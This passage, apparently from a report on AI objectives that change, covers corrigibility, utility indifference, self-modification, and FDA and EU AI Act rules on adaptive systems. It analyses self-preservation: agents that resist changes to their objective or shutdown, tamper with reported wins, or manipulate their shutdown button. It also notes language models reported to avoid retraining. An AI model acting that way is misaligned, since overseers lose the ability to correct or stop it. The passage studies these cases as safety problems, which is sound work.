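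Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left wrongly specified models to future work. They also point out that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Preferences that change

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the value of the robot's action as the result of a chance move that happens before the robot or the human acts. The robot therefore has to discover a value that is already fixed, although people's wishes are often less settled.

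Suppose a robot sees its owner choose coffee on 100 mornings and then switch to tea for good. If the robot assumes that her preference never changes and that she picks the wrong drink 5% of the time, each coffee multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 19 and each tea divides them by 19. The robot will need to see 101 teas before it concludes that she prefers tea.

Designers can fix this by letting θ change. If the robot allows a 1% chance each day that her preference has switched, seeing her choose tea twice raises its probability that she prefers tea to about 80%. This is ordinary adaptation to drift, and the robot's objective is still to serve whatever she wants now. But that objective can also give the robot a reason to influence what she wants.

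*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with a recommender system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first he rates a day with them at −100 and a day without them at 10. Once converted, he rates a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. Over ten days, the totals depend on which of his ratings count:

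| Ratings that count | Show conspiracy theories every day | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the time | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

Even complete data on Bob would not help the designers choose a row, as with the news app's reader who came to prefer angry headlines.

The rule in the middle row leaves Bob alone, which makes it seem the obvious choice, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one, even if he later began to have doubts. The rule can also make people miserable, as in another example where a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that followed his first wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

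Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more, even on days when she will be tired. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat both cases the same way.

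The paper compares eight rules, and in some situations each one either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with having no system. This rule protects Bob, but it also prevents the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem either. Under the first rule in the table, converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third day, so a recommender that planned two days ahead would not convert him. But one that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the loss of the reader's trust comes later.

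One reply is that Bob has a true preference underneath the changing ones, and the system should try to learn that. The objective would then again be fixed but unknown. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a preference exists, and argue that designers couldn't identify it even if it did. Designers would need either a correct model of every bias in Bob's feedback, or feedback Bob gave while fully informed, calm and impartial.

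The reply works better in milder cases. If Bob's ratings changed only because he came to believe something false, we can reasonably say that he still wants the same things and judge the recommender by what he would say if he knew the facts, though somebody still has to choose that standard. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose tastes change.

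### Discoveries that make a goal unclear

A goal can also stop making sense because of what an agent learns about the world, even if nobody's wishes change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and what states the world can be in. Suppose an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal would no longer refer to anything in it.

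To show how an agent might translate a goal, de Blanc describes one that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program searches for translations between the two models that let each predict the other's movements and sensations as accurately as possible. The second row below gives the best result from ten runs, and the last two rows use it to translate two different goals:

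| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. If people had instead told it to stand in the third of the four cells, the translation would send it to the fourth of five. That is correct if they wanted it next to the right-hand end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. Both descriptions fitted the same cell in the old corridor, so nobody had to say which they meant, and the agent can't find out by exploring the corridor again.

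Here data almost changes an objective by itself, because the agent can't carry on with the goal as written. The discovery means that somebody has to restate the goal, but it doesn't determine how. The bank had a similar problem when AI assistants began shopping for its customers and its rule on unauthorised payments no longer clearly applied.

De Blanc calls his own method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes. He rejects this approach because people care about the world outside the agent, and the signal is only a stand-in for that world.

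### Why an agent might resist a new objective

An agent may also have reason to keep its old objective when people want to replace it. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their objectives from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of Omohundro's talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. By the agent's original standard, burning books is worse than doing nothing.

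An AI system can have reason to resist a change to its objective even if it has no instinct for survival. For example, a far more capable version of the news app could plan ahead and expect 100 clicks a minute if nobody interferes. Suppose the publisher is about to give it the objective of selling subscriptions, after which it would get 60 clicks and sell 20 subscriptions a minute. Its present objective counts only clicks, so it would evaluate the change as a loss of 40 clicks a minute. It would therefore have reason to prevent the change if doing so lost fewer clicks than that, even if it knew that the publisher really wanted subscriptions.

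This applies only if the agent can foresee the change, judges it by its present objective, and has some way to affect it. An ordinary ranking system meets none of these conditions, and a thermostat has no model of its own dial. Omohundro also allows for three unusual exceptions. An objective might refer to itself, so that changing it is the best way to satisfy it. Storing an objective might take up so much space that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would be harmful to the agent, and let others know in order to deter them from attacking.

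*AI prediction case study 5* identifies a further assumption, that AI systems will restate their goals as a utility function. Omohundro bases this on a theorem that other agents, or the environment, can exploit any decision maker that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility. But a system can be exploitable in principle and never meet anyone who exploits it. (Experimenters have reported some language models acting to avoid retraining, but such models are not explicit utility maximisers.)

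Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out more exactly which agents would protect their objectives. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug through which it can replace its objective with one that awards the maximum score of 1 for everything. Suppose it now wins 70% of its games, and would win 10% afterwards because its moves would no longer matter to it. Three kinds of agent would value the change differently:

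| Agent | Objective it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it expects from itself | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either present or future | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The same as now | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Realistic | The present one | What the change would lead to | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, and in the worst case its only remaining goal is to survive and keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses to make it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent would not modify its utility function, as long as it modified itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues prove, without that condition, that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy makes only harmless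 modifications.

A designer worried about self-sabotage would therefore want the realistic agent. But if the original objective was wrong, Everitt and colleagues expect this agent to resist having it corrected. This is an inference from the same reasoning, because their model includes only changes the agent makes to itself. Their result also doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

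### Making an agent indifferent

If a change makes an agent worse off by its own standard, designers could try to compensate the agent exactly for the loss. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses this method, called utility indifference, for an agent with a shutdown button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the aim more generally, for a switch that replaces one objective with another. The agent should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to prevent people from pressing it or to make them press it.

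The news app gets 100 points for its clicks if the publisher leaves it alone, and would get 20 for its subscriptions after a switch. If the designers add a bonus of 30 after the switch, the total is 50 and the app still has reason to resist. If they add 200, it has reason to provoke the switch, perhaps by behaving badly. A bonus of 80 makes the two outcomes equal. In general, if the agent has taken action a before anyone presses the switch, the bonus has to be

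bonus(a) = E[old objective | no switch, a] − E[new objective | switch, a]

With this bonus, the app won't give up any clicks to make a switch more or less likely. It will pursue subscriptions properly after a switch, because its actions no longer affect the bonus.

The system also won't give up a single click to keep its shutdown switch working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a shutdown command would take a little extra effort, but the agent has no reason to make that effort, because if the machines would keep running after a shutdown, the expected score for shutting down falls and the bonus rises by the same amount.

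The method also gives the agent a reason to press its own button in some circumstances, because the agent values each action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. On tails, the bonus brings the agent's score up to 10 as well. The agent therefore calculates that building the arm doubles its expected score, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. The news app could similarly arrange for the publisher to change the app's objective whenever the news was dull.

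Soares and colleagues thought that treating hypothetical cases differently might solve the problem with the coin. They considered the problem with the machinery harder to solve, because compensation is central to the method. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

### Moving up one level

The coffee robot keeps a single objective even when its owner changes to tea. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can give an agent one fixed objective however people's wishes change. Once somebody has chosen a rule for scoring a complete history of events and wishes, the designers can include the history in the agent's description of its situation and give it the score as its reward at the end. The proof takes the scoring rule as given, so it doesn't help anyone choose a row in Bob's table.

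Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for an objective that gives the highest score for following it, so any system can be described as having had a fixed objective all along. This description is informative only if people can state the rule in advance and say what behaviour would break it. The assistance game meets this condition, because a robot that knew its owner wanted tea and brought coffee anyway would be breaking its rule.

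Moving up a level also has a practical benefit. If learning what people want means improving an estimate of θ under the same objective, a realistic agent has reason to keep learning. If it instead means replacing one objective with another, the agent has reason to make itself stop learning, because its later self would no longer serve its present objective.

But uncertainty about θ doesn't make the agent uncertain about the rule. Soares and colleagues imagine designers who tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by showing dissatisfaction. The agent could learn from data whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist the designers' attempts to turn it off and stop it drugging people, because the drugs increase the satisfaction it was told to maximise.

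A system that learns its objective can therefore still have a reason to resist changes to the rule that defines what it learns. The coffee robot has no reason to oppose its owner's change to tea. But if she decides that it should serve her whole family, including a son who wants the kitchen to himself in the mornings, its engineers have to change whose preferences θ represents. A robot that foresaw this and judged it by the present rule could count it as a loss, as the news app did with subscriptions. The engineers could add a second rule for revising the first, but they would face the same problem if they wanted to change the second.

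The robot's switch to tea is functional adaptability as the standards define it. The caution in TS 25058 applies to the decision to serve the family, which the robot could not learn no matter how many mornings it spent with its owner.

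## Specifying and assessing an adaptive system

Before engineers change whose wishes the coffee robot serves, they need to know who is entitled to ask for the change. A specification for an adaptive system should state this in advance, along with the objective, the range of data changes the system has to handle, and the events that call for a new assessment.

Suppose the bank's contract for its fraud classifier says only that "the system shall adapt to changing needs". Nobody can test this requirement, because it doesn't specify which change to apply, how to score the result or what score counts as a pass. After six months, the supplier can claim to have met it whether or not the classifier behaves differently, by saying either that the system has adapted or that the bank's needs haven't changed. The wording also covers changes in both thieves' methods and managers' views on false alarms,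 although the supplier may have planned only for new methods of theft.

A testable version might look like this:

| Item | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Find card payments that the account holder did not authorise |
| Specified objective | Lowest total cost of errors, where a false alarm costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 9 |
| Who may change it, and how | The head of card risk may set the cost of a missed fraud anywhere from 2 to 20, in writing, and the classifier must follow within a day. Any other change of objective is a new project |
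| Changes in the data | Fraud rates from 0.5% to 4%. Two weeks after a change, the total cost must be within 5% of what a classifier built for the new conditions would achieve |
| Triggers for a new assessment | A fraud rate outside that range, a kind of payment that the labelling rule doesn't cover, or a new target such as scams |

The third row separates the new objectives the classifier must accept as delivered from those the bank would have to pay engineers to build.

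TS 25058 gives useful advice on some of these items, though outside its clause on functional adaptability. It recommends that an AI system have clear owners who are accountable for its expected benefits. For robustness, it recommends describing normal operating conditions by a set of clearly defined attributes, then testing beyond them to find where the system breaks. It also suggests a backup for abnormal conditions, such as a queue of cases for people to decide by hand. The bank could use such a backup when the fraud rate leaves the agreed range.

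Like the news publisher, the bank's managers could change their minds without changing anything in the system. The table omits this trigger because no event marks it. To catch such a change, the bank could ask the managers once or twice a year whether they would still accept a good score under the present rule.

### A two-by-two test

An evaluator can separate adaptation to data from acceptance of a new objective by changing the two independently. This takes four runs:

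| | Objective unchanged | Objective changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data unchanged | Score by the old rule. A worse score than at the start means that the system has made harmful changes that nobody needed | Score by the new rule. A poor score means that the system did not take on the new objective |
| Data changed | Score by the old rule. A poor score means low functional adaptability | Score by the new rule. A poor score could mean a failure to handle either change, or the two together |

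Each run should start from an identical copy of the system and allow the same time, computing power and number of new labels. The evaluator should score the system on cases it has never trained on. When the objective changes, the evaluator should announce the change through the channel given in the specification, since the system could not discover the change from the data.

The run in which nothing changes can reveal a system that retrains in response to false drift alarms, or an agent that learns bad habits from its own notes. Tests of goal drift belong in the lower left cell, because the emails that pressure the agent are new data.

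For the fraud classifier, the evaluator can use the bank's test set of 10,000 payments. Let the data change by making fraud rarer, so that it falls from 2% of payments to 0.9%, and let the objective change by lowering the cost of a missed fraud from 9 to 4. Either change alone moves the best cut-off for L(x), the measure of how typical a payment is of fraud, from 5.4 to 12.25. Both together move it to about 27.6. Suppose that at this last cut-off the classifier catches 20% of frauds and flags 0.5% of legitimate payments. The total costs are then:

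| | With the original cut-off | With the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 900 | 900 |
| Fraud becomes rarer | 708 | 658 |
| A missed fraud costs 4 | 700 | 650 |
| Both | 618 | 338 |

When fraud becomes rarer, the score of a classifier that doesn't adapt still improves from 900 to 708, because there are fewer frauds to miss. An evaluator who compared only the scores before and after would think the classifier had adapted. The right comparison is between 708 and the 658 it could have achieved by adapting.

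The last row shows why the evaluator needs the separate runs. A classifier that adjusts to the lower fraud rate but ignores the new cost ends up with a cut-off of 12.25 and a total cost of 500. One that uses the new cost but ignores the lower fraud rate gets the same result, so the bank can't tell from the total cost which one it has bought.

A real test should use more payments than this. In the run with rarer fraud, the saving of 50 has a standard error of about 36, so a perfectly adapted classifier could easily seem to have gained nothing. With 100,000 payments, the expected saving would be more than four times its standard error.

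### What a single score hides

Now suppose the bank wants one number for adaptability. A reasonable choice is the share of the avoidable cost that a product avoids:

score = (cost with original cut-off − actual cost) / (cost with original cut-off − lowest possible cost)

One product retrains itself every night but has the old costs built in. Another never retrains but lets the bank enter new costs:

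| | Fraud becomes rarer | A missed fraud costs 4 | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains, fixed costs | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Never retrains, adjustable costs | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The two products have the same average score, but a bank whose thieves often invent new methods should buy the first, and a bank whose managers often change the system's objectives should buy the second. A bank should therefore ask for the scores in the first two columns and ignore the average.

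TS 25058 avoids this mistake because it recommends measuring functional adaptability on a new dataset. The first product then scores 1 and the second scores 0. These scores are correct, but they don't measure how either product handles new objectives. CEN's draft of the new 25059 adds a quality called "service adaptability", which readers could easily confuse with both abilities. It is the degree to which a service can change, for example in its functions, its staff's skills or how staff communicate with users.

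The best tools in TS 25058 for testing a new objective are in its clause on user controllability, which covers systems that people are supposed to be able to control. ISO/IEC suggests checking four properties of each control. If the bank treats its cost setting as a control, they would work as follows:

- **Correctness.** The classifier moves its threshold to 0.2 when the head of card risk sets the cost to 4. It stays as it is after an incorrect instruction, such as a cost of −4.
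- **Duration.** The evaluator times the change from the instruction to the first payment that the new threshold decides.
- **Reliability.** The evaluator introduces faults on purpose, for instance by cutting the power halfway through the change, and checks that the classifier doesn't end up with the new cost and the old threshold.
- **Number of operations.** The evaluator counts the steps that the operator has to carry out.

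The committee does not connect this clause with its note on changed objectives. The checks suit only objectives that engineers have provided a control for, so they would show that the bank's cost setting works but would not help with scams.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Regulators have a similar problem with AI that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This would be very slow for a model retrained every month, so a 2022 law lets the agency authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one.

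FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding. It recommends that a plan have three parts, which the previous edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2024), explains at length. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

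Under the protocol, the manufacturer should compare every new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, because small losses add up. Suppose a model is allowed to lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity, the share of real cases that it detects, and each update loses 1.5. If the manufacturer compares each update only with the previous version, every update passes, even though the model has lost 7.5 points after five updates. Compared with the original, the second update already fails because the total loss is three points. If a change fails its tests and the cause lies in the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out.

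By law, changes under a plan must keep the device within its *intended use*. FDA adds that they should generally also stay within its "indications for use", a narrower statement of the conditions and patients that the device is for. Its hypothetical examples show where the agency would draw the line:

| Device | Change | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin, as planned | No |
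| Patient monitor | The retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to say so | Yes |
| Feeding-tube checker | Retraining on new X-rays makes it better at finding misplaced tubes, as planned | No |
| Feeding-tube checker | Retraining on the same collection of X-rays teaches it to find collapsed lungs | Yes |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a group of patients follows the plan | No |
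| Ventilator adviser | The same retraining uses a different reference standard | Yes |
| Skin-lesion analyser | It works with more smartphones whose cameras meet the planned minimum | No |
| Skin-lesion analyser | It uses a heat-sensing camera that the plan didn't mention | Yes |

The feeding-tube checker is the clearest case of a new objective with old data. In the example, the model detects collapsed lungs with the same sensitivity and specificity as misplaced tubes (specificity is the share of healthy cases it correctly passes). The manufacturer still has to apply, because the agency has not considered how well a device should detect collapsed lungs or what happens when it misses one.

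The change in the ventilator example is subtler because the model's purpose and patients stay the same. Changing the reference standard, which is the method for deciding what the right answer was, changes how people judge the model. The patient monitor example shows that a new purpose can also begin with ordinary retraining. The data gave the model a new ability, but the manufacturer created the new purpose by deciding to advertise it.

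A device can need a new application even when its objective hasn't changed. The analyser with the heat-sensing camera still characterises skin lesions, and it needs an application only because its manufacturer didn't plan for that kind of image. The FDA therefore distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones, and its intended-use condition limits what a manufacturer can plan.

In August 2026 Proscia received FDA clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx, a digital platform on which pathologists make diagnoses. According to Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026), the clearance includes a change control plan and compatibility with a particular slide scanner. The case illustrates change control plans better than adaptive AI, since the law allows such plans for many kinds of device. Adding support for a second scanner would be much like adding new smartphones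 in the FDA's example, while having the software grade tumours by itself would be closer to the collapsed-lung example.

FDA expects that most amendments to a plan will need a new application. Like the coffee robot, the manufacturer can act freely under the rule but can't revise the rule on its own. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA may treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure.

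A plan can also include updates that software installs without human review. The agency says it will consider these updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far they can go. Other countries are interested in the approach. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, from Medmarc, an insurer of medical companies, reports that an international forum of device regulators has published guidance meant to harmonise the rules for software.

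### Purpose and modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than medicine, and its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, as the lender's model does, but expressly exclude detecting financial fraud, as the bank's classifier does.

The Act defines *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider can therefore change a system's intended purpose by changing its sales material. The maker of the patient monitor would do this by advertising that the monitor can make predictions.

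Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

The Act has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after their release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. According to the Act's preamble, the rule is for systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording is close to functional adaptability and does not cover changes to what the functions are.

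On one reading of the definition, however, a provider could avoid a new assessment even for a change of purpose, as long as it had planned the change from the start. Under the preamble, a system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system, but a preamble can only guide how courts read a law, not override it. The American statute is clearer, because a plan can never take a device outside its intended use.

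The two regimes also differ in who checks the plan. FDA staff review a change control plan before authorising the device. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it also assesses its own planned changes.

The Act applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The original timetable set August 2026 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in products that already need approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A lender should therefore check its deadline in the latest consolidated text, not the 2024 version. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, a term whose definition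 leaves many questions open.

### When only the balance of errors changes

Both regimes place strong emphasis on a system's purpose, so an update that keeps the purpose but changes the trade-off between different kinds of error is a good test of them.

Suppose the patient monitor in the FDA's example detects 95% of crises, and its plan allows a loss of up to three percentage points in return for fewer false alarms. In a year with 1,000 crises, an update raises missed crises from 50 to 70 and cuts false alarms from 20,000 to 12,000. The update passes if the result is statistically sound.

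Whether the update is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. The hospital gets 8,000 fewer false alarms but misses 20 more crises, which is 400 fewer false alarms for each additional missed crisis. If its doctors consider a missed crisis 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the update is a mistake, though nurses may respond faster when fewer alarms are false, which would count in its favour. The plan limits how much sensitivity can be lost but does not specify how to weigh the two errors. Within that limit, the manufacturer can change the weights it gives them, and so its specified objective, without asking anyone.

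This is a reasonable compromise, since the agency reviewed the margin and the margin limits the harm. But an update that stays within the plan can still change the system's objective. A more careful plan would state how many extra missed crises a given reduction in false alarms could justify. The FDA could then see if a manufacturer wanted to change that figure.

The AI Act handles this case less well. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender, of whom 1,000 would default, and an update has this effect:

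| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants rejected | 400 | 700 |
| Defaulters approved | 500 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Share of good applicants rejected | 4.4% | 7.8% |

The purpose is still to assess creditworthiness, so the update is a substantial modification only if the provider didn't plan it and it affects compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the provider to declare its accuracy metrics. If the provider has declared only overall accuracy, its documents haven't changed, although 300 more people who would have repaid can't get a loan. If it has declared both error rates, the change is at least visible, and a regulator could argue that the first assessment no longer describes the system.

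Again, the better solution is to set a range beforehand. The provider could state in its first assessment that the system will reject fewer than 5% of good applicants. An update that raised this share to 7.8% would then fall outside the planned changes, and the provider would have to show that the system still complied.

### Objectives that arrive with each instruction

A change control plan depends on the manufacturer being able to list the changes it expects. This is difficult with a language model in a hospital, because a doctor might ask it to summarise a patient's record and, a minute later, to recommend a dose. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator sees that the model has been given a new objective.

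In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the general approach. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed framework's two axes as how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

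These are sensible measures of risk, but a single general-purpose device can occupy many points on the chart. A poor summary that a doctor checks is a minor problem, whereas a wrong dose could kill someone. A regulator would have to either judge the device by the most dangerous request it will accept or require it to refuse some requests, in which case the permitted requests become the intended use. The manufacturer should then test whether the device can switch between permitted requests and whether it refuses the others, even when a user rewords them.

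No settled rules exist yet. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to draft guidance on generative AI by autumn 2027 and to finalise its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes similar efforts in Britain.

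The AI Act addresses part of the problem by placing duties on those who repurpose a model. If a lender repurposes a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, even if the lender has only written an instruction and changed no parameters. The rule therefore depends on the system's purpose, as the note in TS 25058 would suggest.

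The Commission uses a different test for the models themselves. Under the indicative criterion in its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable, and a third of 10²³ for others.

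A rough calculation shows how high this threshold is. The number of operations needed to train a language model is approximately

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. If a company retrains the whole of an existing model, the number of parameters is the same as before, so only the tokens matter. Suppose the original developer used 10 trillion tokens. A company would have to train the model on more than 3.3 trillion to cross the line. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o praise dictators would come to 2.4 million tokens at 400 tokens each. That is about 1.4 million times too few, and a new instruction to the model uses no training at all.

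The computing-power threshold can also apply to changes that don't affect the objective. A company that trained a model on several trillion tokens of recent text only to update its knowledge would become a provider. Computing power, like the number of changed parameters, is a poor guide to whether the objective has changed.

In the Commission's defence, the threshold determines who has to document a model's training, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. It makes sense for these duties to depend on how much training a company has done. A small company that fine-tunes a model for customer service would gain little from writing such documents, and if it used the model for a high-risk purpose, the rules for that purpose would still apply.

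The rules still leave a gap for small modifications intended for low-risk uses. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code to make a programming assistant uses far less compute than the threshold, and a programming assistant is not normally a high-risk system. If the code is careless and the model starts giving harmful advice on other subjects, neither rule requires a new assessment. The company could detect the change by asking the model the same questions unrelated to coding before and after fine-tuning, with some in a format that resembles the code it trained on.
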